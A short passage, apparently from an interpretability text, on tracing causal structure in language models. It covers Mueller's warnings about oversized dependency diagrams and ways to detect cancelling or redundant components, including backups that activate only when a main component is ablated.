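Mueller warns that a search that keeps every local dependence will produce a diagram too large to interpret. His search for the causes of the number-sequence feature also found features that respond to numbered citations. These may reflect the texts he used more than how the model continues a list. He recommends searching on more varied data, then testing the result on inputs that differ from that data in controlled ways.

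An experimenter studying a particular component can avoid most of the search. To find cancellation, they can change the component, note which later components respond, and freeze those one by one or in groups to see whether any were cancelling its effect. To find redundancy, they can again use recordings, this time to shortlist components with similar values. $D$ and $E$ take identical values on every input, and Chen and colleagues found that the interchangeable inputs in GPT-2 usually came from components with the same known function. This shortlist would omit a backup that stays at zero until the main component fails, because its recorded values look nothing like those of the component it replaces. An experimenter can find that backup only by removing the main component and recording what changes downstream.
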